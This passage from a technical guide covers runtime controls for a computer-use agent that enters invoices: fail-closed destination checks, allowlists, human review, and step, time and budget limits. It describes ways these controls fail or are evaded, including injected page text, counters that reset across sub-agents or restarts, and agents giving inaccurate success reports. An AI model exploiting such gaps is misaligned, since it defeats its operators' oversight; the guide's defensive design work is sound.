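A fail-closed policy refuses the action in both of the last two rows. The rows differ only in whether checking again after the refusal could help. The shop will still be unlisted in five seconds, so a second check is pointless there, but it could help with Edge, which may have recovered by then.

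The invoice runtime could produce the three verdicts like this:

```
def verdict(action):
    try:
        process, address = receiver(action)
        if address in ("", "about:blank") or still_loading(process):
            return UNCONFIRMED
        if may_act(process, address):
            return ALLOWED
        return NOT_ALLOWED
    except Exception:
        return UNCONFIRMED
```

Only one line returns ALLOWED, and any error, including a bug in the check, causes a refusal. The call to `receiver` needs its own short time limit because a frozen browser may never respond.

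Many programs have no separate result for an unconfirmed destination. nika_engine's *policy.rs*, part of a program that runs automated workflows, can allow a request, block it with a reason, or require approval. It blocks addresses that it cannot parse or that have no host, and it writes "fail-closed" in the reason. The code includes a test to keep an old bug with unparseable addresses from coming back, so an earlier version probably let them through. Blocking these addresses is safe, but another program would have to search the text of the reason to determine whether waiting might help.

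The distinction also matters to the people who fix the problem. Microsoft lists dozens of error codes for computer use in Copilot Studio. If a website is not on the allowlist, the code is `CuaWebsiteIsNotAllowlisted`, and Microsoft suggests adding the site. If the machine is unreachable, the code is `ConnectionNotEstablished`, and Microsoft suggests checking that the machine is online. No code is specifically for a site that the runtime could not identify. If such a failure were reported as `CuaWebsiteIsNotAllowlisted`, an employee who followed the advice would add a site to the allowlist when the real problem was a frozen browser.

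### Why a destination may be unconfirmed

Most causes are ordinary:

| Cause | What the runtime finds | Does it pass by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| A blank tab | `about:blank`, or no address | Usually, if a link opened the tab and its page is on the way. An empty tab that the agent opened stays blank. |
| A page still loading | An address that may be about to change | Usually, within seconds |
| A lost connection to the browser | An error, or no answer | Sometimes, if the runtime can reconnect. Not if the browser has crashed. |
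| A remote desktop | A picture, with no address or process behind it | No |
| Two sources that disagree | Edge reports the accounting site, but Windows reports another program's window under the click | Only if one of the reports was out of date |

When two sources disagree about which site or application is active, the runtime should not simply accept the one that permits the action, because the other source could then never block anything. A pop-up that has just closed may explain a brief disagreement. A lasting disagreement is more worrying because it may mean that another window is covering the form or that an impostor is reporting the address.

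Products differ most on blank tabs. Browserbase hosts browsers for agents. Its manual *Allowed Domains* describes an experimental allowlist that exempts `about:blank`, `chrome://` and `file://` addresses. A copy of Browser Use's security code always allows `about:blank` and the new-tab page but refuses other addresses that have no host. AWS's sample for Nova Act refuses all of these.

It makes sense to exempt blank tabs, because a new browser often starts with one and the agent has to be able to leave it. But a web page can open a window at `about:blank` and write its own text and buttons into it. The invoice runtime can therefore refuse clicks and keystrokes in a blank tab while still letting the agent open a listed address from it, because that command specifies its destination. Exempting `file://` addresses is harder to justify, because they display files stored on the browser's machine.

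### Amazon Nova Act's guardrail

Nova Act's "state guardrail" is a function that the developer writes and that the toolkit calls after each observation, meaning each time it has looked at the browser. This is AWS's sample, shortened and renamed:

```
def guardrail(state):
    host = urlparse(state.browser_url).hostname      # 1
    if not host:                                     # 2
        return BLOCK
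    if any(fnmatch(host, p) for p in BAD_HOSTS):     # 3
        return BLOCK
    if any(fnmatch(host, p) for p in GOOD_HOSTS):    # 4
        return PASS
    return BLOCK                                     # 5
```

Line 2 blocks an address without a host, and line 5 blocks a host on neither list. Because line 3 comes before line 4, the function also blocks a host that appears on both lists.

With only invoices.example.com on the good list, four addresses give these results:

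| Address | Host | Deciding line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://invoices.example.com/new` | invoices.example.com | 4 | Pass |
| `https://shop.example.net/order` | shop.example.net | 5 | Block |
| `about:blank` | None | 2 | Block |
| `chrome-error://chromewebdata/` | chromewebdata | 5 | Block |

Chrome uses the last address for its own error page when a site fails to load. If the accounting site briefly went down, the sample would treat the error page as an unlisted website called "chromewebdata".

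All three blocks have the same effect. According to AWS, `act()`, the function that gives the agent a task, raises an `ActStateGuardrailError`. Suppose a link on the accounting site opens a scanned invoice in a new tab, and the toolkit checks the browser while the tab is still blank. The sample fails closed and has no way to wait, so the task ends with the same error as a visit to the supplier's shop, even though the invoice might have appeared half a second later.

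A developer can fix this without weakening the rule by changing their own function to record "no host" or "unlisted host" before it returns BLOCK. The program that catches the error could then use that record to determine whether to wait and restart the task. Repeating the task immediately after every error would be worse than stopping, since the agent would return to the same tab and fail again.

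The timing also limits what the guardrail can prevent. Like access control in the preview of Copilot Studio, it can stop actions on an unlisted page but cannot undo the request that opened the page. AWS describes guardrails as controlling which addresses the agent can visit. Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, the manual published with the code, describes them as controlling where the agent can act, which is closer to how they work.

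### Possible responses

A runtime can respond to an unconfirmed destination in six ways, and can combine them:

| Response | When it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the one action | Always | The agent stays where it is and may ask again |
| Withhold the page from the model | Always | The model cannot help to recover |
| Read the destination again, a fixed number of times | Blank tabs, slow pages, brief disconnections | Adds a delay, and cannot help with a remote desktop |
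| Return to a known address | Stray tabs and pages that never finish loading | Unsaved work may be lost |
| Ask a person | Someone is available and can see more than the runtime | The run waits, perhaps for hours |
| End the run | Nothing else has worked | The remaining work is not done |

Refusing an action is enough if nothing has changed yet. According to Browserbase's *This session can only navigate to domains on its allowlist*, the notice shown after a blocked navigation, the session is still active and can continue to any allowed domain. The unlisted page never loaded. But when the destination cannot be confirmed, the agent may already be on a site or in an application it should not be using, and refusing its next click would leave it there.

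The runtime should also withhold the page from the model until it has confirmed where the agent is, since the page may contain injected instructions. A 2026 change to the open-source agent hermes-agent, *fix(security): add SSRF protection to browser_navigate*, makes the program check the final address after each navigation. If a public address has redirected to a private one inside the network, the program sends the browser to a known address, `about:blank`, and returns an error, so the model cannot read the private page with its next command. The change also makes the program block every address if the module that checks addresses fails to load.

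Recovery can fail. When the Browser Use code detects a tab on an unlisted site, it tries to close the tab, and if that fails, it logs an error. Nothing else in that part of the code stops the agent from acting in the tab, though another part of the toolkit might. The invoice runtime should check the destination again after its own recovery, as with any other action, before the agent continues.

An agent can safely read an address again, but repeating most other operations can do harm. A second click on "Save", for example, might enter the same invoice twice. Amazon's toolkit retries a timed-out request to its service once by default, and Amazon warns that this can increase the cost if both requests run. The number of rereadings still needs a limit because a page may never finish loading.

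### Asking a person

Copilot Studio can email a question to a human reviewer. According to Microsoft, the run pauses until the reviewer answers and stops automatically if nobody answers by the deadline given in the email. The developer sets this deadline. Treating silence as a refusal is the right rule for requests that arrive at night, when the reviewer may be asleep.

The weakness is that the model's behaviour triggers the request, and Microsoft warns that this may not happen every time a person would want it to. Microsoft also says in its FAQ that these requests do not guarantee that the agent follows the customer's rules, and it recommends other controls such as allowlists. When the destination cannot be confirmed, ordinary code in the runtime should send the request, because the runtime has the result of the failed check and the model may not.

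The request may also never reach a reviewer. Copilot Studio has separate error codes for a tool with no reviewers and for a request it could not send. A runtime that continues in either case fails open.

A reviewer's answer, even a prompt one, is useful only if the reviewer can find out where the agent is. Microsoft cautions that a reviewer who did not start the run probably cannot see its activity, and so cannot properly verify the request. Nova Act lets a reviewer either approve a request, by looking at a screenshot and picking an answer, or take over the live browser. Approval suits a question such as whether to pay an expense claim, but it is a poor way to confirm a website, because the reviewer sees only the same screenshot as the model, and a screenshot can show a forged page. During a takeover, the reviewer can open the accounting site directly, and the runtime can then confirm the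 address itself.

A pending action can also become outdated while the run waits for an answer. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a manual for developers who build agents, the program saves the state of a paused run and resumes it when the answer arrives, which may be much later. OpenAI's example, a request to cancel order 123, keeps its meaning after a delay because it names its target. But a click at coordinates 412, 300 could land on something else if the page has changed. After a long pause, the invoice runtime should discard the old click, check the page and let the model choose again from a new screenshot. For authorised security testing, OpenAI also tells developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

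### A decision procedure

For the invoice agent, the runtime could follow these steps whenever the verdict is anything but "allowed":

1. Refuse the action, cancel the rest of the batch, and send the model nothing from the page.
2. If the destination is unconfirmed, read it again after half a second, then after two more seconds, then after five more. Reconnect to the browser first if the connection has dropped. Skip this step for a remote desktop.
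3. If a reading shows an allowed destination, take a new screenshot and let the model choose its next action.
4. If the destination is not allowed, or is still unconfirmed, close the stray tab, open the accounting site's start page and check its address.
5. If the start page is confirmed, find out whether the accounting site saved the last invoice, and then let the agent continue.
6. If the start page cannot be confirmed, or the run has already needed step 4 twice, end the run. When an employee is on duty, the runtime can ask for a takeover first and end the run if the request expires.

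Step 3 does not carry out the original click, even though the site is allowed, because the screenshot it was based on is now out of date. Choosing again takes one extra step, which adds 15 seconds and 5 cents at the rates used earlier. If confirmation fails in 1% of steps, this adds an average of about 6 seconds and 2 cents to a 40-step run, not counting the time spent waiting.

The limit of two recoveries in step 6 applies to the whole run. If the runtime counted recoveries separately for each page, an injected instruction could send the agent to a series of unlisted sites, and the count would restart at each one.

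### What to tell the model

A vague message such as "action failed" encourages the model to try again. It may reasonably conclude that it missed the button. The message should state that the runtime refused the action, whether trying again could help, and what the agent can do instead:

| Situation | Message to the model |
|---|---|
| The runtime is still reading the address | None |
| The site is now confirmed | "The runtime did not carry out your last action, because it could not identify the page in time. Choose your next action from this new screenshot." |
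| The site was not on the list | "The runtime did not carry out your last action, because this run's policy does not include that site. Do not open it again. You are back on the accounting site." |
| The runtime has ended the run | None. The reason goes to the log and to the staff. |

The runtime should not send the model a message while it is rereading the address, because the model can do nothing useful in that time and the message would only use up a step. Any message it does send should have fixed wording that leaves out the page's title and address. An attacker could put instructions to the model in either one, for example with a page at `https://example.net/the-user-has-approved-this-site`. Staff who investigate can find the real address in the log.

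Chrome's planner gets a similar explanation when the User Alignment Critic, the separate model that reviews each action, rejects one, and can then revise its plan. Parker adds that the planner can return control to the user after repeated failures. But nobody is there to take control of the invoice run. Microsoft acknowledges that its computer-use agents sometimes enter loops when the screen is not as expected. A clear message makes another attempt less likely, but the runtime still has to count the refusals and end the run.

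### How often a false alarm would end the run

Suppose that confirmation wrongly fails in 1% of steps, and that the runtime ends the run at the first failure. A run of 40 steps gets through only if all 40 confirmations succeed. If the failures are independent, the probability is:

```
0.99^40 = 0.67
```

A third of the runs would end for no good reason. With one run per working day, the company would lose about 83 of 250 runs a year.

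One re-read changes this dramatically. If it also fails 1% of the time, independently of the first reading, both fail in only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of steps:

```
0.9999^40 = 0.996
```

The company would now lose about one run a year.

But the second reading often fails for the same reason as the first. A browser that has frozen for a minute will not answer half a second later, and no number of readings can find an address in a remote desktop's picture. The benefit depends on how often the re-read fails when the first reading has just failed:

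| Chance that the re-read fails too | Runs of 40 steps that get through |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 99.6% |
| 10% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 81.8% |
| 100% | 66.9% |

Longer waits between readings make it less likely that a single cause affects them all, so the procedure waits half a second at first and five seconds at the end. A new connection to the browser may also help. The runtime should not use a screenshot instead, because a page can forge what it shows.

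Failures can also cluster in particular runs. If a faulty update made every confirmation fail on 1% of days and none on the others, the average failure rate would still be 1% of steps, but 99% of runs would pass every confirmation. The other 1% would fail even if the runtime re-read the address many times. A company should count failures and log the cause of each, because a slow page and a broken update need different repairs.

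### The case for failing open

Some people would rather let the action through, on the grounds that most failed checks are false alarms that stop useful work when the agent is on the right site. If the alarms are frequent enough, somebody will switch the check off, leaving the company with less protection than a lenient check would have given it. A single but believable anecdote comes from *Disabling OCSP*, a thread on Mozilla's support forum, in which a Firefox user reported that an organisation's internal sites were failing certificate validation at random and that the organisation had temporarily disabled one of the browser's certificate checks.

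Browser makers have argued about the same choice for years. A certificate links a website's name to the key the site uses to prove its identity. If someone steals the key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to check for revocation by asking the authority when they connected to a site, often through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If no answer came, a browser could reject the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail).

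In *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, Chrome engineer Adam Langley described testing browsers by sending their traffic through a program that answered every certificate revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 opened the site with no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 removed only the mark for a higher grade of certificate. Chrome 12 on Windows showed a small warning that Langley expected many people to ignore. It refused to connect only when a site had told browsers to insist on encryption, and Langley later changed that behavior too.

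Browser makers had serious reasons not to insist on an answer from the certificate authority. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often block everything except the sign-in page until the guest signs in, including traffic to the authority. If browsers required an answer, one authority's breakdown could also disable large parts of the web. Langley added in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that attackers would then have a reason to overload the authorities' servers.

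Yet he also argued that soft-fail was useless against the attack it was meant to stop. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The revocation check may work 99% of the time, but an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a stolen key, and someone who can do that can generally block the check as well.

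Langley allowed one exception, for cases where the attacker cannot make the check fail. For example, someone who emails a signed program to a victim may have no control over the victim's network, so a soft-fail check of the signature still makes the attack harder.

A web page that an agent visits can often make the address check fail by loading indefinitely, opening blank windows, or running code that freezes its tab. If the invoice runtime failed open, a page on an unlisted site could do this and then receive the agent's clicks. The runtime would still catch many honest mistakes, because most of them do not coincide with a failed check. But the 1% of checks that fail would probably not be random, because addresses are hardest to read while a new page or tab is opening, which is also when the agent is most likely to have arrived at the wrong site.

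Browser makers now rely less on online checks to learn whether a certificate has been revoked. The Chromium Projects explains that Chrome generally makes no online revocation checks and instead receives a list of selected revoked certificates. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that since version 137, desktop Firefox has kept a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. Firefox updates the record every 12 hours, which takes about 300 kilobytes a day, and checks it on the user's machine, so an attacker can no longer defeat the check by blocking a request. Checking locally also avoids the old online requests, which delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds.

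Hard-fail is still used where one organisation controls both sides. Microsoft's *Enable online OCSP/CRL checks* describes an Edge setting for soft-fail checks, which is off by default because such checks "don't provide a significant security benefit". Microsoft's *Specify if online OCSP/CRL checks are required for local trust anchors* describes another setting, which makes Edge treat a certificate as revoked if it cannot get an answer. This setting applies only to certificates from authorities installed on the machine, such as a company's own. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* gives hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible" as the general aim.

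The invoice company's situation is closer to that of the Edge customer with its own authority than to that of the whole web. The company manages the machine, the browser and the list. The list and the browser that reports the address are both on that machine, so confirming the address does not depend on a distant server. A false alarm delays some invoices by a few hours and does not disable anyone else's website. Failing open is easier to defend for an agent that reads public pages in a disposable browser with no saved passwords, because a wrong click there can do little harm.

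The company can also reduce the temptation to switch the check off. Before the agent works on real invoices, the company can run it for a week on a test copy of the accounting site, log every unconfirmed destination, and fix the common causes. If the check still stops too many runs, it is usually better to give it more reliable evidence, for example by connecting directly to the browser instead of using a remote desktop. An employee with forty unpaid invoices and a deadline should not be able to switch the check off alone.

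## How are step and time limits enforced, and how should a run that reaches one end?

The invoice agent's record allows 40 steps and 10 minutes. To enforce these limits, the runtime needs a definition of a step, a clock that keeps running when a page or the runtime hangs, and a way to stop without leaving an invoice half entered.

### What counts as a step

Suppose the agent enters one invoice in three answers. The first requests a screenshot. The second is a batch of five actions: click the supplier box, type the name, click the amount box, type the amount and press Enter. The third reports that the invoice is finished and requests nothing. The size of this run depends on the unit:

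| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Model answers that request actions | 2 |
| All model answers | 3 |
| Transitions in a graph with one node for the model and one for the tools | 5 |
| Single actions | 6 |

With a limit of 4 steps, the run finishes if the runtime counts answers as steps. If it counts graph transitions, the agent submits the invoice, but the run stops before the final message. If it counts actions, the run stops before the agent types the amount.

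Toolkits for building agents use all of these units. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the manual for its Agents SDK, describes a loop in which each turn is one call to the model plus any tools it requests. Handing the task to another agent also repeats the loop. A second OpenAI guide with the same title calls an entire run one "application-level turn", so a developer can't tell what a limit covers from the word "turn" alone.

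Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the manual for the Claude Agent SDK, tells developers to set the turn limit to the number of turns that use tools, plus one for the final text. Without the extra turn, the run ends with no final response. An earlier version of the manual described the limit as counting only the turns that use tools, so a developer who still sets it that way could lose the final response.

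Nova Act uses a simpler unit, the step, which AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* (2026) defines as one cycle in which the model observes the page and takes an action.

LangGraph, a toolkit from LangChain, represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are pieces of the program. Its `recursionLimit` setting counts supersteps, which are rounds in which LangGraph runs every node that is ready, according to a reply based on the source code in the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* In a graph with one model node and one tool node, 40 passes through the agent loop take about 80 supersteps.

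| Toolkit | What it counts | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Model calls, each with its tools | Not specified in the manual | An error, unless the developer supplies a handler |
| Claude Agent SDK | Model answers | None | A result marked `error_max_turns`, with no final response |
| Nova Act | Actions in the browser | 30 | An error |
| LangGraph | Supersteps | Not specified in the reference | An error |
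| Strands Agents | Model calls, each with its tools | None | The requested tools finish, and the run stops with the reason `limit_turns` |

The last row comes from *strands.types.agent*, the reference for the Strands Agents toolkit. Two of the five toolkits apply no limit unless the developer sets one, so a developer who forgets or misspells the setting may get an unlimited run, much as a missing allowlist can leave an agent unrestricted. The invoice runtime should refuse to start a run if either limit is missing.

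### How a counter can miss work

The simplest way for an agent to do more work than a step limit was meant to allow is to batch several actions into one step. In TanStack, a toolkit for web developers, the *maxIterations* setting limits model turns, and one turn can produce many tool calls. If the invoice agent returned ten actions in every answer, it could perform 400 actions within its 40 steps. TanStack advises developers who need a limit on tool calls to count those separately.

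The invoice runtime can limit both counts, for example to 40 answers and 120 actions. Before starting a batch, it should check that enough actions remain to finish it. If only two actions remain and the agent asks for five, it is better to refuse all five, because carrying out only the first two could leave text in the wrong state.

Sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of its task, can multiply a run's step limit. If each of the main agent's 40 steps starts a sub-agent with its own allowance of 40, the run could reach 1,640 steps without any agent exceeding its limit. Docker's *Budget* limits money, tokens (the short pieces of text by which companies meter model use) and time in the company's agent software. Agents that name the same budget share one allowance, and a budget for the whole run covers every sub-agent. Docker's reason is that separate allowances would let a run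 multiply its limit by starting more agents. The same reasoning applies to steps.

Some counters also start again during what a company would consider one run:

- Strands Agents counts separately each time a program calls the agent.
- In the Claude Agent SDK, a message that is still waiting when the turn limit is reached starts a new turn count.
- Nova Act applies its limit to each call of `act()`. A script that splits the invoice work into five calls could take 150 steps at the default setting.

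The toolkits reasonably give each request a fresh allowance, because a conversation can last all day, so the invoice company has to keep its own total. The runtime can store the total under the run's identifier, outside the agent's process, and increase it before each model call. Sub-agents, retries and restarted runtimes all use the same identifier. If the runtime cannot read or update the total, it should stop the run, because otherwise a broken counter would allow unlimited steps.

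### Elapsed time and active time

Amazon recommends using Nova Act's step limit rather than its timeout, because the time per step varies with the load on the model's servers and the speed of the website. That is a good reason to have a step limit, but a run also needs a time limit. If a page hangs, the current step never ends, so the step count stops rising and the run never reaches its step limit.

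A time limit can count elapsed time, which runs from start to finish, or active time, which leaves out pauses. Docker counts only the time its agents spend working. An elapsed limit would run out while a person was reading or taking a break, and their next message would end the session at once. Amazon's tool for measuring how long Nova Act has worked also subtracts time spent waiting for a person, though Amazon warns that the result is approximate.

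A limit on active time suits conversations, but an unattended run also needs a limit on elapsed time. Suppose the company allows the invoice agent 10 minutes of active time. The agent works for four minutes, asks an employee a question at 6 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 a.m. the next day. It has six minutes left, but its sign-in has probably expired and somebody else may have entered the invoices. The company could also limit the run to one hour from start to finish.

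The runtime should measure both with a monotonic clock, which only moves forward. The ordinary clock can jump when Windows corrects it, and a jump backwards would lengthen the run.

### Giving every call the time that is left

Many runtimes check the clock only between steps. Docker, for example, checks its time limit between turns, so a model call or tool that has already started runs to its end. Suppose the invoice company's agent has a 10-minute limit and, on a fast day, takes 9 seconds per step. After 30 steps, or 4.5 minutes, it opens a page that never finishes loading. The function that loads pages has its own timeout of 8 minutes, so the runtime doesn't check the clock again until 12.5 minutes into the run.

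The remedy is to give each call the shorter of its own timeout and the time left in the run:

```
deadline = monotonic() + 10 * 60

def time_for(own_timeout):
    left = deadline - monotonic()
    if left <= 0:
        raise TimeUp
    return min(own_timeout, left)

load_page(address, timeout=time_for(8 * 60))
```

At 4.5 minutes, `time_for` returns 5.5 minutes instead of 8, and the run ends on time.

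Noumi and colleagues use the same calculation in their penetration-testing system. In the configuration they report, one call to the tool that tests for SQL injection (database commands hidden in a website's input) may last 30 minutes, and all tool calls in a session share a total of 60 minutes. After 45 minutes of tool use, the next call can last at most 15 minutes. They need the shared limit as well because calls that each stay within 30 minutes can still add up to hours. One of their scans, which normally took under an hour, ran for six hours because a tool kept investigating a single parameter.

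The invoice runtime should also recalculate the time left before every attempt, including retries. Nova Act times out a request after 60 seconds by default and retries it once automatically, so a single request can take two minutes. Amazon's example of a custom setting allows five 90-second attempts, or 7.5 minutes in all.

### A clock outside the runtime

The deadline in the code above has no effect if the runtime freezes, so a second program, often called a watchdog, has to watch the time. It starts before the runtime and ends it after, say, 10.5 minutes. The extra half minute gives the runtime time to shut down in an orderly way first.

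The watchdog can fail too, so a stricter arrangement is to make access expire. The filtering proxy could accept the invoice machine's connections for 11 minutes from the start of a run and refuse them afterwards. The agent would then lose its connection to the accounting site even if the runtime and the watchdog both froze.

An outside watchdog cannot cancel a request that has already left the machine. If the agent submits an invoice one second before the watchdog stops the runtime, the accounting site may still save it. The runtime also has no time to write a report once the watchdog acts, so it should record its progress throughout the run.

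### Choosing the limit from successful runs

The number of steps an employee takes to do a task is a poor guide to the number an agent needs. *OSWorld-Human*, a 2025 study of desktop agents cited in *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026), found that even the strongest agents took substantially more steps than the routes people had written for the same tasks. Amazon's experience with Nova Act suggests that raising the limit brings diminishing returns. The company finds the agent most reliable on tasks that take fewer than 30 steps, and advises developers to split longer ones.

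The invoice company can measure this for its own task. It runs the agent 100 times on a test copy of the accounting site with a generous limit of 100 steps, and notes when each successful run finishes. The results might be:

| Limit | Runs that would have succeeded | Steps spent on the ten runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 41 | 200 |
| 30 steps | 79 | 300 |
| 40 steps | 88 | 400 |
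| 60 steps | 90 | 600 |
| 100 steps | 90 | 1,000 |

One set of trials is enough for the whole table, because a run that finished in 27 steps would also have finished under a limit of 30. This holds only if the company doesn't tell the agent its limit, since an agent told it has few steps left may hurry. The trial limit also has to be generous, because the company would have missed the nine runs that succeed between steps 31 and 40 if it had tested with a limit of 30.

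Raising the limit from 30 to 40 steps gains those nine runs at little cost. After 30 steps, 21 runs are still going, and ten more steps for each would cost at most $10.50 at 5 cents a step, or about $1.17 per extra success. Raising the limit from 40 to 60 gains only two more. The ten hopeless runs use all 20 extra steps, which alone costs $10, so each extra success costs more than $5. If an employee can finish a stopped run by hand for $5, the best limit in the table is 40.

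A limit of 20 would lower the bill for model use, but it would also stop 49 runs that were going to succeed, and employees would have to finish them at a cost of $245. The estimate for the slowest runs is uncertain because it is based on only two of them. The company should repeat the trials when the model or the accounting site changes.

Noumi and colleagues derive a formula for time from the same comparison. They assume that a tool's running times follow a Pareto distribution, in which most runs are short and a few are extremely long. After *t* minutes, the chance that the tool finishes within the next short interval is α/*t* per minute, where a smaller α means more very long runs. If a finished run is worth *v* and each minute costs *c*, waiting is worthwhile as long as *v*α/*t* is greater than *c*. The best time limit is therefore:

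```
limit = α × v / c
```

With an α of 0.5, a value of $30 for a finished run and a cost of 50 cents a minute, the limit is 30 minutes. When α is 1 or less, the average running time without a limit is infinite, so a limit is essential.

The formula is reliable only if its assumption about running times holds, and Noumi and colleagues did not measure its results in practice. They calculate that when α is uncertain, a limit that is too long costs far less than one that is too short. Choosing a longer limit for that reason suits a scanner better than the invoice agent, because *c* covers only the cost of running. An agent that has been lost for 50 steps can also enter wrong amounts, and the company should include that risk in the cost of each further minute.

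### Stopping between linked actions

A limit can stop a run at any point, including between two actions that must both be completed. Suppose the agent enters each invoice and then marks its scan as processed. If time runs out between those two steps, the next day's run finds the scan unmarked and enters the invoice again, and the company may pay the supplier twice.

The best protection is to start only work that can finish in the time left. If the slowest invoice in the trials took 60 seconds, the runtime should not give the agent another when only 40 seconds remain. This wastes a little time on most days, but the run usually ends between invoices rather than partway through one.

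Slow pages can still make the estimate wrong, so the runtime also needs a reserve. Noumi and colleagues advise keeping 5 to 10% of a session's budget for reporting, so that the report can still list what was left untested if a scan runs out of time. For the invoice run, a 10% reserve is one minute, so the agent has to stop working after 9 minutes, and the page load in the earlier example gets 4.5 minutes instead of 5.5. Ordinary code in the runtime should do the closing work, because a confused agent would probably use the reserve to continue what it was already doing.

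Toolkits make this easier or harder by what they return at the limit. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* documents the error that LangGraph raises, and nirgi reported that the caller does not get the agent's partial results along with it. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, contains a similar complaint about finished work that the user could not retrieve. Both are single reports, but the remedies exist:

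- LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a graph can track its remaining steps and return its results before the error.
- The OpenAI Agents SDK lets developers supply a handler that returns a prepared final answer at the turn limit.
- Anthropic includes the session's identifier in the result even after an error, so that a program can resume the session later.

Strands Agents checks its limits at the start of each turn, so tools that the model has already requested finish and the program can reuse the conversation. However, a slow tool can push the run past its time limit. The invoice runtime can avoid both unfinished batches and overruns by checking, before it starts a batch, that enough time is left for all of it.

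### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved record from which a later run can continue. For the invoice agent, the best time to save one is after the accounting site has confirmed an invoice and the runtime has ticked off its scan. A checkpoint saved partway through a form would be little use because the form will probably be empty when the browser reopens.

Wang tested what happens without such records. He gave agents based on three models the same tasks and failures and changed only the interface to their tools. When he interrupted an operation, agents that could resume it recovered in all 72 matched comparisons, and the others recovered in none. The result was the same when the program lost its working memory and only some agents had state saved elsewhere. These differences are unsurprising, because each test removed what recovery required, but they show that a better model could not make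 up for the missing record.

Resuming a session in the Claude Agent SDK restores the conversation, including the files the agent has read and the actions it has taken, but does not restore the accounting site to its earlier state. OpenAI points developers to outside systems such as Temporal, Restate and DBOS, which save a program's progress so that it survives a restart. With any of these, the invoice runtime still has to check the page and take a new screenshot before the agent continues. It should also restore the number of steps already used, or each restart would give the agent a new allowance of steps.

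### An invoice submitted but not confirmed

Suppose the agent has a nine-minute limit and submits invoice 4481 from supplier 17 at 8 minutes 50 seconds, but the accounting site has not replied when time runs out. The site may have saved the invoice and its reply is late or lost, in which case submitting it again would be a mistake. Otherwise the invoice never arrived and still needs to be submitted.

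Wang uses this situation to argue that some failures do not depend on how well the model reasons. If both cases look the same to the agent and require different actions, no model can be sure of choosing correctly. The runtime can solve this by finding out which case it is in or by making the same action safe in both.

To find out, the runtime can spend the reserve searching the site's list of invoices. This only reads data, so repeating it does no harm:

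| Result of the search | Entry in the report | What the next run does |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice is there with the right amount | Entered | Ticks the scan if necessary, and moves on |
| The invoice is not there | Submitted, not found | Searches again, and enters it only if it is still missing |
| The list does not load | Submitted, unknown | Searches first, and leaves the invoice to an employee if the search fails |

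The middle row does not allow an immediate retry because the site may still be processing the first attempt. The site will almost certainly have finished by the next day.

The second way is to use an idempotent operation, which has the same effect however often the agent repeats it. If the accounting site refuses a second invoice with the same supplier and number, the agent can safely resubmit invoice 4481 whether or not the first attempt arrived. The company should test that the site refuses the duplicate, because some sites may only show a warning that an agent could click through.

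In one of Wang's experiments, the server completed an operation but its reply was lost. Interfaces with this kind of protection reduced duplicates by 56.9 percentage points across 72 comparisons (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4). In a smaller test with a real database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and the protected ones none. Wang caused these failures deliberately, so the results measure how well the protection works when a reply is lost, not how often that happens.

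### The closing report

A stopped run needs a report that nobody could mistake for a completed one. Noumi and colleagues label every part of a scan that ran out of time "BOUNDED-BY-TIME", because a partial scan that looks complete hides whatever it did not test. Docker records which limit ended the run, the amount used, the maximum, and the setting that an administrator would have to change. For the invoice run, the report could be:

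```
result:                  stopped by the time limit
agent's time:            9 min 0 s of 9 min
steps:                   34 of 40
entered and confirmed:   invoices 1 to 8
submitted, unknown:      supplier 17, invoice 4481
not started:             invoices 10 to 12
scans not yet ticked:    supplier 17, invoice 4481
```

The runtime should compile this from its own log and from the accounting site, because the model's account is less dependable. In another of Wang's experiments, the tools gave false reports of success or failure, and letting agents check the actual outcome reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough to avoid these errors. Because the effect varies by model, a company that may change models has good reason to check the outcome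 in code.

### Who may extend a limit

An agent near its limit may request an extension, but something other than the agent has to grant it, because the agent is badly placed to judge whether more time is justified. It can have a good case, such as when one invoice is left and the run is going well. But an agent that keeps entering a rejected date may also expect each new attempt to work, and an injected instruction could tell it to ask for another thousand steps.

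Docker lets a person choose to continue a run that reaches its iteration limit, but a budget stop is final, and someone must edit the configuration to raise the budget. The budget rule suits the invoice company better, because an employee who sees a "Continue?" button every evening will soon press it without reading.

A rule set in advance can also grant extensions without anyone on duty. One of Wang's own experiments reached its spending ceiling before it had finished. He raised the ceiling under a rule specified for the evaluation and resumed the same experiment with the same model, task and settings. An equivalent rule for the invoice agent might be:

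```
extension:    10 steps, 2.5 minutes and 50 cents, once per run
condition:    the accounting site confirmed an invoice
              within the last 8 steps, and the runtime
              has refused no action in this run
otherwise:    close the run
```

The condition depends on invoices the site has saved, so a stuck agent cannot meet it by claiming progress. The rule raises all three limits together because the agent could not use ten more steps without enough time and money.

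Restarting a stopped run also extends it. Amazon suggests that developers may try again with a different request after an error such as exceeding the step limit. If a scheduling program retries automatically every ten minutes, the 40-step limit applies to each attempt separately, and the agent can work all night. The company can prevent this by setting a combined daily limit for all attempts at the same invoices. Only an employee should be able to raise that limit.

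## How can spending be stopped before it passes the limit?

The invoice agent's record allows $2 for model use. The runtime can count steps as they happen, but the exact price of a model call is available only after the provider has answered and charged for it. To keep spending below $2, the runtime has to account for the most the next call could cost before sending it.

### Why cost rises faster than the step count

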